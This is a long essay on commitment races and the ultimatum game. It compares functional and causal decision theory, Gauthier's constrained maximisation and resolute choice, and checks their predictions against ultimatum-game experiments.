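Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem off and on since 2009, and he thought everyone who tried it had got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Wei Dai didn't know how to turn that into even an informal decision theory. He found it just as plausible that rational agents would race as cleverly as they could, or mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky then granted that there was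 a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

In his answer to Wei Dai, Kokotajlo sketched an agent that maximises expected utility but never takes an action it classifies as letting itself be exploited. If enough agents have defences like this, bullies no longer gain from bullying. DiGiovanni objected that the would-be bullies can reason in the same way. A proposer may think it will lose bargaining power unless it binds itself to demand $9, and may avoid learning about responders for fear of weakening its resolve. The responder's firmness doesn't deter such a proposer, because the proposer chose its policy without taking that firmness into account. When the two meet, the proposer is carrying out a commitment that looked profitable when it was made, so its demand isn't obviously stupid.

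Kokotajlo replied that an agent is exploited only if its opponent gains. An agent that never gives in can't be exploited, though it may suffer a great deal from opponents who attack without gaining anything. Whether it's better never to give in depends on how many such opponents there are. Kokotajlo expected few, and suspected that various asymmetries favour fair agents, but he said he wouldn't still be working on the problem if he thought these asymmetries solved it. DiGiovanni accepted the point about exploitation, which he considered almost trivially true.

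The two sides differ mainly over how alike capable agents will be. DiGiovanni thinks there is a substantial probability that such agents will never converge on one decision procedure, and cites the lasting disagreement among well-informed people about what it means to "win" in thought experiments in decision theory. He argues that a fair policy would be as reliable as Yudkowsky hopes only if a player's decision to demand more than its share implied that its opponent does the same. He sees no reason to expect such a close link between agents with separate histories.

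Another commenter argued that although Yudkowsky's policy gives the opponent a reason to be fair by Yudkowsky's standard, the opponent can adopt a policy that gives Yudkowsky a reason to change that standard. Suppose a proposer offers $3 to responders whose fair share is $3 or less, and $1 to everyone else. Against a responder who applies the random rejection rule with a fair share of $5, this proposer averages three cents less than by offering $5. The responder averages 55 cents, and would get $3 if it lowered its fair share to $3. The proposer gains on average if more than about 1.4% of these responders lower their fair share. If the rule's exponent were 1.5 instead of 1.01, about 39% would have to do so.

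Yudkowsky answered that sensible agents don't play a game in which the more sophisticated player gets $9. Against anyone who tries, he would refuse every offer below $9, however sophisticated they were. The commenter replied that the refuser loses money too. He also thought that a rule against rewarding sophistication was already a standard of fairness, and saw no reason why most agents would share it. Yudkowsky's reply shows how a player can avoid rewarding opponents who respond to its policy, but it doesn't show that the player will be paid.

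### An opponent that cannot respond

Firmness helps least against a fixed player, which the literature often calls a rock. An example is a proposer that would offer everyone $1 no matter what responders did.

If the demand doesn't depend on how responders behave, like a stuck price on a vending machine, an FDT responder should take the dollar, as it would from any proposer that can't predict it. But if somebody built the machine because they expected responders to accept, a policy of refusing would have given them a reason not to build it.

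Often the responder can't tell which it is facing. Suppose that with probability *d* it is dealing with a designer who can predict its policy, builds the machine on foreseeing acceptance, and otherwise offers $5. With probability 1 − *d* the machine is natural. A responder who accepts gets $1 in either case. A responder who refuses gets $5 from the designer and nothing from the natural machine, so refusing is better when

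$$5d > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d > \tfrac{1}{5}$$

The responder can improve on both by applying the random rejection rule and accepting $1 about 55% of the time. The designer would then average slightly less than $5 from the machine, so the designer offers $5 instead. The responder still collects something from natural machines.

| Probability *d* of a designer | Always accept | Always refuse | Accept 55% of the time |
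|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.55 |
| 5% | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.77 |
| 10% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 20% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.44 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.50 | $2.78 |

Random rejection thus beats plain acceptance once *d* is a little above 10%.

This reasoning can fail when designers predict perfectly. A responder who always refuses will then meet only natural machines, so when it meets a machine, it may conclude that the machine must be natural and that it can safely accept the offer. But a responder who reasons like this accepts from every machine, and designers who foresee that will build machines to exploit it. The responder must therefore not treat its own policy of refusing as evidence that nobody designed the machine. It can use independent evidence, such as a reliable record of how the price came to be stuck.

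Whether someone designed the machine matters only if the designer would have acted differently had it expected a refusal. Suppose the designer foresees the responder's policy with probability *a*, and builds the machine whenever it fails to foresee it. If *d* is the probability that the machine was designed, always refusing beats always accepting only when *ad* is above one fifth. At *a* = ½, the responder must think it more than 40% likely that the machine was designed. Below *a* = ⅕, it should accept even when it is certain of this. If a proposer rushed to commit without considering responders at all, the responder should treat it like a machine that nobody designed, which is why the commitment race is hard to escape.

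### Is there really any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that players don't have to rush. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) A player has to commit before it simulates its opponent, and before its own reasoning grows too complex for the opponent to simulate, but it can meet both deadlines without hurrying. It can think for as long as it likes about bargaining in general, settle on a moderate demand, and only then simulate its opponent. The post considers rocks either too stupid to matter or the work of a more intelligent being, who is then the real opponent.

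Moderate demands can still overlap slightly, so the post adds a rule to limit the damage. Suppose each player commits to $5.10 of the $10. Each destroys whatever the other takes above $4.90, and then destroys another 50 cents for every dollar by which its own share falls short of $5.10. If both end up with *u* dollars, then

$$u = 4.90 - 0.5\,(5.10 - u), \quad\text{so}\quad u = 4.70$$

They lose 60 cents between them instead of everything. The extra punishment makes large demands risky. If each player only cut the other back to $4.90, a player could demand $7 at no risk, since it would get $7 from a timid opponent and $4.90 from anyone else. But the players lose little only when their demands overlap slightly. If each demands $6, they end up with $2 each. The rule also requires a player to be able to destroy the other's share without losing its own, which a responder in the ultimatum game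 can't do.

The author soon lost confidence in the main argument. In a note dated 13 April, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because a player choosing its commitment might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to come under the opponent's influence. In a note dated 16 April, the author described a "potentially fatal flaw". A firm player could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rock that became a rock before learning of the exception. The firm player earns money by yielding to such rocks, and the exception can't have encouraged them to become rocks, since they didn't know about it. Becoming a rock may then be the winning strategy for players who don't know that it wins. These are the opponents for whom *a* is zero in the calculation above. The author still thinks the rule for overlapping demands could stop a small clash from turning into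 a disaster.

One reader instead defends refusing a rock's offer as punishment for the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the rock can no longer decide anything. If unfair bargainers routinely turned themselves into rocks and hid their origins, responders would come to suspect every rock. In the calculation, the trick raises *d* until refusing is the better choice. The post's author thinks this model may be better than the original one, but had trouble seeing how a responder's refusal could influence a much simpler mind that can't simulate the responder. The author tentatively suggests that complicated minds may rely on some simple patterns of reasoning that simpler minds can anticipate.

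### Making a clash less costly

Since nobody has shown how to rule out incompatible commitments, some researchers try to make them less destructive. One suggestion under *The Commitment Races problem* is to commit only to a procedure. Players would promise to agree on the facts when they meet and then apply a bargaining solution such as Nash's. They could keep learning until then without weakening their positions, but they would still have to agree on which solutions were acceptable.

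Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy, the safe Pareto improvement, that doesn't require even this much agreement. They consider people who delegate a game to representatives without knowing how the representatives will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves each person at least as well off as before, whatever the representatives would have done. Nobody has to estimate the chance of a clash or say which split is fair.

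In the ultimatum game, the two people could tell their representatives to choose demands as they otherwise would. If the demands are compatible, nothing changes. If they clash, the proposer's representative offers $5 and the responder's representative accepts one time in five, so each person gets $1 on average instead of nothing.

The improvement is safe only if the representatives keep making the same demands. Oesterheld and Conitzer ensure this by assuming that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way. Without that assumption, as with renegotiation, players who know that a clash has become less harmful may demand more. If a clash paid each player 50 cents in the game of hard and soft policies, the equilibrium probability that a player chooses the hard policy would rise from 0.8 to 0.89, and each player's expected payoff would fall from $1.80 to $1.44.

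DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask when players would choose such a safeguard for themselves, without relying on representatives whose behaviour is given. Their renegotiating programs guarantee each player $1 in the ultimatum game, under the assumptions described earlier. A safeguard like this suits a commitment race because a player can adopt it without knowing what its opponent considers fair, and without lowering its own demand. But it has to be in place before the players' commitments clash, because a player that has irrevocably bound itself to refuse can't add it afterwards. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, DiGiovanni recommended leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems and putting safeguards of this kind in place early. These safeguards don't affect bargains that would have succeeded anyway, so a proposer who holds out for $9 against a responder who will settle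 for $1 still gets $9.

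## Is it rational to refuse money that is already on the table?

A CDT responder that has signed a contract to refuse low offers turns down $1 because the penalty for accepting is larger than the offer. An FDT responder turns down the same $1 without a contract, even though accepting would leave it a dollar richer. Philosophers disagree about whether refusing without a contract can be rational.

### The case for taking the dollar

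The responder has already received the offer, and refusing can't raise it. The players will never meet again, nobody else will learn what happened, and the responder wants only money. It gets $1 by accepting and nothing by refusing.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) calls the principle behind this reasoning Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that knows its situation and what each option would bring should take the option that brings the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, because an agent with no uncertainty doesn't need to calculate expected utility. He doesn't discuss the ultimatum game, but a responder who refuses $1 violates his principle.

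Suppose a friend of the responder can answer in its place at the last moment. She wants the responder to have as much money as possible, and the proposer never considered that she might step in. She would accept the $1. An FDT agent in her position would accept it too, because no prediction of her answer shaped the offer. A defender of CDT can then ask why accepting is right for the friend but a mistake for the responder.

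A disposition to refuse can still be worth having. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that a good reason to acquire such a disposition needn't make it rational to act on it. Suppose a pill would make the responder unable to accept less than $9. Taking it before the proposer makes its prediction would be worth $8. If a $1 offer came anyway, the pill would make the responder refuse a dollar, and having had a good reason to take the pill wouldn't make refusing a good choice.

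MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion but dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational. He applies the causal test separately to acts, dispositions and anything else one might assess. The responder's best disposition may therefore be to refuse, even though its best act is still to accept.

### The case for refusing it

A proposer that can predict responders makes better offers to those who would refuse $1. Some defenders of CDT call this a reward for irrationality. Arbital replies that the proposer, like the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, isn't rewarding irrationality but acting in its own financial interest. It doesn't care how a responder arrives at its policy. CDT's defenders could fairly call the game rigged if the proposer made good offers only to responders who chose their answers alphabetically. But any responder can have a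 policy of refusing $1, whatever its reasoning.

Supporters of FDT also argue that CDT is unstable. Before the prediction, a CDT responder would pay almost $8 for a contract that bound it to refuse anything below $9. If a $1 offer arrived anyway, it would pay almost $1 to get out of the contract. Arbital compares this to paying to throw a switch and then paying again to throw it back. An FDT responder would make neither payment, and FDT's supporters hold that a useful pattern of choice can't be irrational.

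A defender of causal decision theory can reply that circumstances change between the two payments. The contract can influence the offer only before the proposer makes its prediction, so each payment is sensible when the responder makes it. The responder is therefore not plainly inconsistent, but it still knows in advance that it will want to undo its own plan.

The instability argument also gives a CDT agent a reason to stop following CDT, but not to adopt FDT exactly. Suppose a CDT responder can rewrite itself on Monday. It will want to refuse $1 from proposers who study it after the rewrite, since the change can affect what they offer. It will still want to accept $1 from a proposer who studied it on Sunday. An FDT responder would refuse both offers if both proposers had predicted it well.

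A more basic objection is that the FDT responder seems deluded. It compares "I refuse, and the offer is $9" with "I accept, and the offer is $1" while looking at an offer of $1. Arbital answers that the worlds an agent imagines when it weighs its options don't exist, so there is no fact for it to get wrong. The agent may imagine them in whatever way makes it richest, provided that its picture of the act it really takes matches the real world. That condition is hard to meet when the responder refuses and the real offer is still $1. A supporter of FDT has to say that when the responder imagined refusing, it gave this outcome a small probability.

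### An offer made by mistake

Suppose the proposer reads responders correctly 99% of the time. In the other 1%, it mistakes a responder with a threshold of $9 for one that accepts any offer, or vice versa.

| | Threshold of $9 | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer reads it correctly | offered $9, accepts | offered $1, accepts |
| Proposer misreads it | offered $1, refuses | offered $9, accepts |
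| Average per game | $8.91 | $1.08 |
| Payoff once an offer of $1 has arrived | $0 | $1 |

The firm responder loses a dollar each time it refuses a mistaken offer, an average of one cent per game. It can't save that cent by refusing $1 in general but accepting it when the proposer has obviously made a mistake. The proposer's mistake was to predict that the responder would accept $1, so accepting would make the prediction correct. A proposer that reads such a policy will find that the responder accepts $1, and will offer $1 in every game.

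An FDT responder can accept a low offer caused by a mistake that has nothing to do with the prediction. Suppose the proposer decides to offer $9 but types "1" by accident, and a reliable record shows the slip. A policy of accepting $1 only when there is such a record doesn't encourage low offers as long as proposers can't forge the record, so the responder takes the dollar.

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski, a researcher who works on theories of this kind, compares complaints about such cases to those of a gambler who took a very good bet and lost. The comparison is incomplete because the gambler has already lost the stake, while the responder can still take the dollar. In another commenter's example, which fits better, a good predictor offers a bet on a coin toss in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1. The predictor pays a winner only if it predicts that the agent would have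 paid after losing. An agent that pays its losses gains 50 cents per toss on average. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs wouldn't pay after losing, since the result is then certain, so it never collects when it wins.

If the proposer makes its predictions by running a simulation, a responder that sees an offer of $1 may wonder whether it is the simulated one. This could give even a CDT responder a reason to refuse. Let *s* be the probability that it is in the simulation, and suppose it would refuse every offer from $2 to $8. If it is simulated, refusing raises the real responder's payoff from $1 to $9. If it is real, refusing costs $1. Refusing is better when

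$$8s > 1 - s, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

This argument works only if the simulated responder cares how much money the real one gets. A purely selfish simulation would not, as one commenter points out about a similar case. The argument also fails if the proposer predicts by proof or by reading faces. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects a related argument about blackmail because he is sure he is the real version of himself.

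### Choosing an act that one knows is worse

MacAskill's best-known example has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she had predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't affect its reputation. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent would take the left box and burn to death to avoid paying $100, even though it can see the bomb.

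In a similar example from Schwarz, a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face such a choice again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. A responder who has been offered $1 could likewise ask how it is relevant that people who refuse such offers are usually offered $9.

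Demski replies that FDT judges a policy by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent sees which case it is in. Even if death counted as a loss of a trillion dollars, a policy of taking the left box would cost a trillionth of a dollar on average and save almost $100. He adds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. If the responder knows only that it has been offered $1, with no proposer who might have offered more, the problem is different and an FDT agent accepts.

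MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier beliefs seems to mean ignoring evidence. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus, should choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by the earlier beliefs is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. A policy can respond to evidence, just as the FDT responder's policy accepts some offers and rejects others. Demski's reply answers the sandwich example but not the bomb, where the policy requires an action that the agent knows will kill it.

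How much an FDT agent must give up depends on the stakes and on how reliably the other player predicts it. One of Schwarz's readers points out that an FDT agent would pay a small demand if the blackmailer made enough mistakes, as it would in mechanical blackmail. Schwarz agrees, but notes that the agent still refuses if the blackmailer is reliable enough. A responder with a threshold of $9 risks far less than a blackmailed agent, and refusing $1 is part of a profitable policy even if the proposer misreads the responder in almost eight games out of nine. People who reject FDT because the sacrifices in these examples are so large therefore have little reason to object to refusing $1. MacAskill and Schwarz object on principle, and their objection applies even to a single dollar.

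### What counts as doing better?

Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better at all. He thinks it is better to judge a theory by how it performs across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By this test, a responder who accepts every offer in the ultimatum game does better than one who refuses anything below $9. If each of the nine possible offers counts once, the first responder averages $5 and the second $1. If the offers are instead weighted by how often a proposer who accurately predicts the responder would make them, the first averages $1 and the second $9. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

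He and MacAskill point out that an FDT agent would do badly in a world that punished FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. MacAskill replies that they haven't defined this class precisely. Schwarz adds that a defender of CDT wouldn't count Newcomb's problem as fair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. The same defender could say that the responder's payoff depends on the offer, which the responder can't control. The two sides disagree about whether the offer depends on the responder's policy, and therefore about whether the ultimatum game is a fair test.

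Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants than change its decision theory. A CDT responder with enough pride would refuse insulting offers, much as one that dislikes inequality does, and proposers who know this would offer it more. One of his readers objects that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and its strategy, and leaves no standard for comparing decision theories. A proud responder may also refuse $1 from a proposer that can't predict anything, while an FDT responder accepts it. And pride doesn't answer the original question, which was about a responder who wants only money.

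### When does a prediction involve the responder's algorithm?

FDT counts a prediction as depending on an agent's choice only if the predictor runs or models the agent's algorithm. MacAskill argues that most predictors don't. In his example, Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tend to take two, and the predictor relies only on the agent's nationality. An FDT agent would then take both boxes. MacAskill finds this odd, because the usual intuition for taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

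The corresponding proposer might know only that people from the responder's town usually refuse less than $5. If it gets the town wrong and offers $1, an FDT responder accepts, because refusing would not have changed where the proposer thought the responder came from. Several commenters defend the same verdict about the Scots, and their defence is convincing in the ultimatum game, because a policy of refusing is useful only if it can improve the offers the responder gets.

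Many predictions fall in between. Demski imagines that a tenth of Scots read the same fairy tale as children and that it influences their choice. If one of them had chosen differently, the others might have too, but this may be too small a change to alter the prediction. If a proposer relies partly on the town and partly on the responder's face, the prediction would also depend only partly on the responder's own policy.

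MacAskill next objects that no sharp line separates a statistical regularity from a prediction. If a regularity gradually became more like a predictor, FDT's advice would switch at some tiny physical change. One commenter replies that any theory that picks the best option has such switches, as when someone chooses between two hotels whose prices slowly change. This reply works well if dependence comes in degrees. A responder choosing between thresholds of $1 and $9 should switch when the proposer has a one-in-nine chance of recognising its policy. At that point both thresholds earn $1 on average, so a small misjudgement loses little money. But if a process either runs the responder's algorithm or doesn't, the value of refusing jumps when the advice switches, and the hotel comparison doesn't help.

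There may also be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign when an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it when an ordinary one shows it. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign has the opposite meaning in the foreign country, but different things if it has its usual meaning. Nothing in the calculators themselves determines what the sign means.

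One reply is that the problem determines which reading matters. If the proposer raises its offer whenever its model of the responder prints "no", then "no" means refusal, whatever language the model uses. This reply works well when the proposer openly runs the responder's program, but it doesn't show how to find every other process that depends on the same algorithm. MacAskill warns that under most accounts of computation, one physical process runs many algorithms at once, so even part of an economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must avoid this, and calls it one of the main obstacles.

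### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier defended a related view long before FDT. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* that it is in an agent's interest to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who share it, and that once the agent has this disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier called such an agent a constrained maximiser. Parfit quotes the principle behind the earliest versions of Gauthier's view: if we acquired a disposition because we reasonably expected it to make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it. Under this principle, a responder that became disposed to refuse low offers in order to get better ones should refuse $1 offered by mistake.

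As Darwall describes the theory, though, a constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements in situations like the prisoner's dilemma and maximises its own utility everywhere else. A responder in the ultimatum game has made no agreement, so on this description a constrained maximiser in that role takes the dollar.

Gauthier also held that a rational agent complies only with roughly fair bargains, even if this means giving up some beneficial deals, because an agent that accepts any beneficial deal invites others to exploit it. A responder that follows this rule refuses $1. For two players, Gauthier's standard of fairness gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so the responder expects $5, or $3.82 if it values money at its square root. His starting point for bargaining leaves out harm that one side has imposed on the other, so the responder could still expect $5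 if the proposer had arranged a $5 fine for refusing.

Gauthier's responder is satisfied with a fair offer. FDT has no built-in standard of fairness, so an FDT responder who knows that a CDT proposer will give in refuses anything less than $9.

Gauthier revised the view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). MacIntosh later listed the conditions Gauthier came to accept. One is that it is never rational for an agent to act on an intention if it expects doing so to leave it worse off than never having had the intention. Another is that an agent can rationally intend an act only if it can expect the act to be rational when the time comes.

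The hitchhiker who pays the driver meets the first condition, since he is alive and would otherwise have died in the desert. A responder who refuses $1 doesn't:

1. Refusing leaves it with nothing.
2. If it had never intended to refuse low offers, it would have accepted whatever the proposer offered, which would have been at least $1.
3. Acting on the intention therefore leaves it worse off than never having had it, so refusing is irrational.
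4. The responder can foresee this, so it can't rationally intend to refuse in the first place.
5. A proposer who understands this offers $1.

The same argument applies to any offer the responder might refuse. Gauthier's later view therefore agrees with FDT about the hitchhiker and with CDT about the ultimatum game, because it treats keeping a promise differently from carrying out a threat, and refusing a low offer counts as carrying out a threat. FDT evaluates both by whether the policy is beneficial on average.

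### Resolute choice

In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), a resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and follows it even when a later step wouldn't look best on its own. A resolute responder that settled on a threshold of $9 before the proposer studied it would therefore refuse an offer of $1 made by mistake.

Unlike an FDT responder, a resolute responder needs a prior plan, but it doesn't need to believe that its present answer has any bearing on the earlier prediction. If it first hears of the game when the $1 arrives, it has no plan to follow. If it did plan to refuse, the proposer detected a plan that already existed, so ordinary causation explains why the plan was worth making.

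The next table shows what a responder does with a mistaken $1 from a proposer who usually predicts well.

| View | The responder had resolved to refuse | The responder had never thought about it |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | accepts | accepts |
| Gauthier's early principle | refuses | accepts |
| Gauthier's later conditions | accepts | accepts |
| Resolute choice | refuses | accepts |
| FDT | refuses | refuses |

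### Two separate disagreements

Part of the dispute is about whether "rational" applies to the responder's act or to its policy. MacAskill and a supporter of FDT can disagree about this even if they agree that refusers get better offers and that accepting a $1 offer made by mistake would earn the responder a dollar. To some extent this is a choice of words, but a responder offered $1 still has to accept or refuse it.

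The other disagreement is about which facts depend on the choice. According to CDT, the offer didn't depend on the responder's answer, and according to FDT it did. Schwarz argues that ordinary English supports CDT here. The natural answer to "What would happen if the agent took only a visibly empty box?" is that the agent would get nothing.

A person can agree with FDT about whether to judge whole plans or single acts and with CDT about what kind of dependence counts, or the reverse. A resolute responder judges whole plans but needs only causal dependence to justify refusing $1. Someone who judges single acts but accepts FDT's account of dependence may also refuse $1, because if they would refuse $2 to $8 anyway, refusing $1 usually goes with an offer of $9 and accepting it with an offer of $1.

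People who favour refusing for different reasons will disagree about the responder who had never thought about the game. Those who care about keeping to plans have no objection if this responder takes the dollar, since it had no plan to keep, but those who think the offer depended on the responder's answer will say that it should refuse.

Schwarz thinks neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. Watching people play wouldn't settle the matter either, since both sides can expect the same offers, answers and payoffs.

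## Do experiments and evolutionary models bear these predictions out?

Experiments can show how people play the ultimatum game, and evolutionary models can show which ways of playing survive in a population. This evidence bears on whether proposers adjust their offers to responders' thresholds, whether people refuse mainly when refusing could have changed the offer, and whether firm responders can survive among players who never reason about algorithms. It cannot settle the broader question of which decision theory is rational, because a defender of CDT can call refusing $1 a mistake however many people do it, and a supporter of FDT can say the same about accepting it.

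### What people offer and what they refuse

Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the sum and responders rejected 16.2% of the offers. Mean offers varied considerably by place, with 26% in an experiment in Peru and 51% in one in Japan. The average offer is therefore about $4 out of $10, far from both the $1 that a CDT responder would get and the $9 that an FDT responder would get from a CDT proposer who can predict the responder's behavior.

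The share that proposers offered depended little on the size of the sum. It fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest sum in the data and the largest, which was worth more than a sixth of a year's income per head. Responders rejected fewer offers when the sum was larger. The random rejection rule doesn't predict this, because its probabilities depend only on the share offered, so a responder refuses $100 out of $1,000 as often as $1 out of $10.

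Some experimenters show the responder an offer and ask for an answer. Others use the strategy method, in which the responder names a threshold before seeing any offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that responders were less willing to accept a given offer under the strategy method. A CDT responder who wants only money would accept every offer in both versions, and an FDT responder would also give the same answers in both. People seem to be stricter when they have to choose a policy than when they respond to an actual offer, even though the proposer doesn't see the threshold in either case.

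*Social preferences across different populations* points out that a 40% offer might come from a wish to be fair or from fear of rejection. If proposers mainly fear rejection, their offers should follow the thresholds in their own community. *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, part of CORE Econ's economics textbook, gives figures for farmers in Kenya and university students in the United States, which the next table converts to a $10 game.

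| Offer | Farmers who accept | Proposer's average gain | Students who accept | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 96% | $5.76 | 90% | $5.40 |
| $3 | 52% | $3.64 | 85% | $5.95 |
| $2 | 10% | $0.80 | 65% | $5.20 |
| $1 | 0% | $0.00 | 60% | $5.40 |

A proposer who wants only money should offer $4 to the farmers and $3 to the students. Those were also the most common offers, made by about half of the farmers and about a third of the students. (The textbook's prose puts the farmers' acceptance rate for a $4 offer at 89% instead of 96%, but $4 is still the best offer at that rate.) These proposers couldn't recognise an individual responder's policy, but they behaved as if they knew how common each threshold was, as in the earlier calculation where a selfish proposer had to make one offer to everybody. This fits the selfish account but doesn't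 prove it, because proposers who disliked inequality might have made the same offers.

The students accepted low offers too often to deter proposers from making them. Every offer below $5 earned the proposer more than an equal split did, and 89% of the student proposers offered less than 40%.

In another experiment that CORE Econ describes, a proposer made the same offer to two competing responders, and either could take it if the other refused. The average accepted offer fell from 43% of the sum with one responder to 26% with two, and each responder refused less often. A refusal costs the proposer nothing if the other responder accepts, so each responder's threshold has less influence on the offer. An FDT responder would lower its threshold for this reason. A responder who refuses to punish the proposer would also lower it, because the punishment no longer works reliably.

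Some refusals can't be explained as bargaining for money. Responders in Papua New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half. CORE Econ suggests they disliked inequality even in their own favour, or didn't want to owe a debt for a large gift. An FDT responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above its fair share.

### Do responders follow the random rejection rule?

Yudkowsky compares the random rejection rule with a set of human acceptance rates. They come from an online experiment with 306 psychology students at California State University San Marcos, each of whom responded to 20 offers from a $10 sum. The experimenters told them that a different earlier participant had made each offer and that a random few would receive the money they had chosen. The students also took a Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10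 together and the bat costs a dollar more, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.)

The next table compares them with the rule's. Yudkowsky read the rates for the high scorers off a graph, so they are approximate.

| Offer | All students accept | Proposer gains | High scorers accept | Proposer gains | Rule accepts | Proposer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 | 100% | $5.00 |
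| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 | 83% | $4.99 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 | 71% | $4.98 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 | 62% | $4.98 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 | 55% | $4.97 |

For the students as a whole, $5 is the proposer's best offer, but only by six cents on average. Given that they also reject 4% of equal splits, they accept $4 almost exactly as often as the rule would allow. They reject offers below $4 much more often than the rule would. An offer of $3 earns the proposer an average of $1.65 less than an equal split, compared with two cents less under the rule.

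The high scorers break the rule in the other direction at $4, by accepting too often. If an offer of $5 earns the proposer $4.95 on average, they should accept $4 at most 82.5% of the time so that offering it isn't more profitable. They accept it about 92% of the time, so a proposer who knew it was facing them would offer $4 and earn an average of 57 cents more than by offering $5. The threshold for counting as a high scorer was also low, at five correct answers out of 17.

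Yudkowsky says the students roughly gave the proposer as much on average as the proposer tried to give them, with extra forgiveness for offers around $4. He calls this more vengeful than his own rule but thinks it may suit a population with many "doves", the lenient responders who make low offers tempting. A higher exponent in his formula means harsher responses, and matching the students' answers to offers of $1 to $3 would take an exponent between 2.4 and 2.8 instead of 1.01. With an exponent of 2.7, offering $1 would beat offering $5 only if about 44% of responders accepted every offer.

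The students were probably not randomising, though. A 45% acceptance rate could mean that everyone accepts $3 a little less than half of the time, or that 45% of people always accept it. Each student saw four offers of every size, so the spread of their individual acceptance rates helps to distinguish these possibilities. The standard deviation for $3 offers was 0.42. It would have been about 0.25 if every student had accepted each $3 offer with 45% probability, and about 0.50 if each student had given the same answer all four times. Most of the apparent randomness therefore seems to come from people having different thresholds. A proposer who can't tell responders apart faces the same odds either way, but the students were mostly not randomising individually, as the rule requires.

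The exact percentages also depend on the procedure. In an earlier experiment, 184 students from the same pool each responded to a single offer of $2, and 54% accepted, twice the rate in the table. Even at that rate, a proposer would have averaged only $4.35 from that offer.

### When the proposer could not have offered more

If people simply dislike unequal outcomes, they should refuse $2 out of $10 equally often whatever else the proposer could have done. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Fehr, Falk and Fischbacher, 2001) tested this with four small games. In each, the proposer could offer 2 out of 10 or choose one alternative, which differed from game to game. The responder knew the alternative.

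| The proposer's alternative was to offer | Responders who refused the offer of 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 44% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 0 | 9% |

Responders refused the same division about five times as often when the proposer could have split the money equally as when the only alternative was to offer nothing.

Yudkowsky reads this result as a sign that people behave like algorithms that know other algorithms are reasoning about them. An FDT responder refuses $2 only if a policy of refusing could bring a better offer, as it could when the proposer could have offered $5 instead. The responder accepts $2 when the proposer had no alternative, because refusing can't improve the offer, and when the alternative was $0, because refusing would push the proposer towards that worse offer.

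The more familiar explanation is reciprocity, meaning that people return kindness for kindness and harm for harm. On this account, a responder refuses in order to punish a proposer who chose to be unfair. A proposer who had no choice does not deserve punishment, and one who gave up the chance to take everything was even kind.

The game in which the proposer's alternative is to offer 8 best distinguishes the two explanations. If the responder wants as much money as possible from a proposer who predicts it and makes the best reply, it should refuse the offer of 2 more often here than when the alternative is 5, because it could get 8 rather than 5. It would have to refuse over 75% of the time to make offering 8 the proposer's better choice, and over 37.5% of the time to make offering 5 the better choice. A responder who only wants to keep the proposer from averaging more than 5 would refuse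 slightly over 37.5% of the time in both games. People instead refused less often when the alternative was 8. Reciprocity predicts this, since it is not very unkind to decline to give away 8 out of 10.

The two lowest rates also favour reciprocity. FDT recommends accepting in both games, but twice as many people refused when the proposer had no choice as when it could have offered nothing. The 18% who refused an offer that nobody had chosen can't have been punishing the proposer or securing a better offer. Some of them may have disliked the inequality, so inequality aversion probably matters too.

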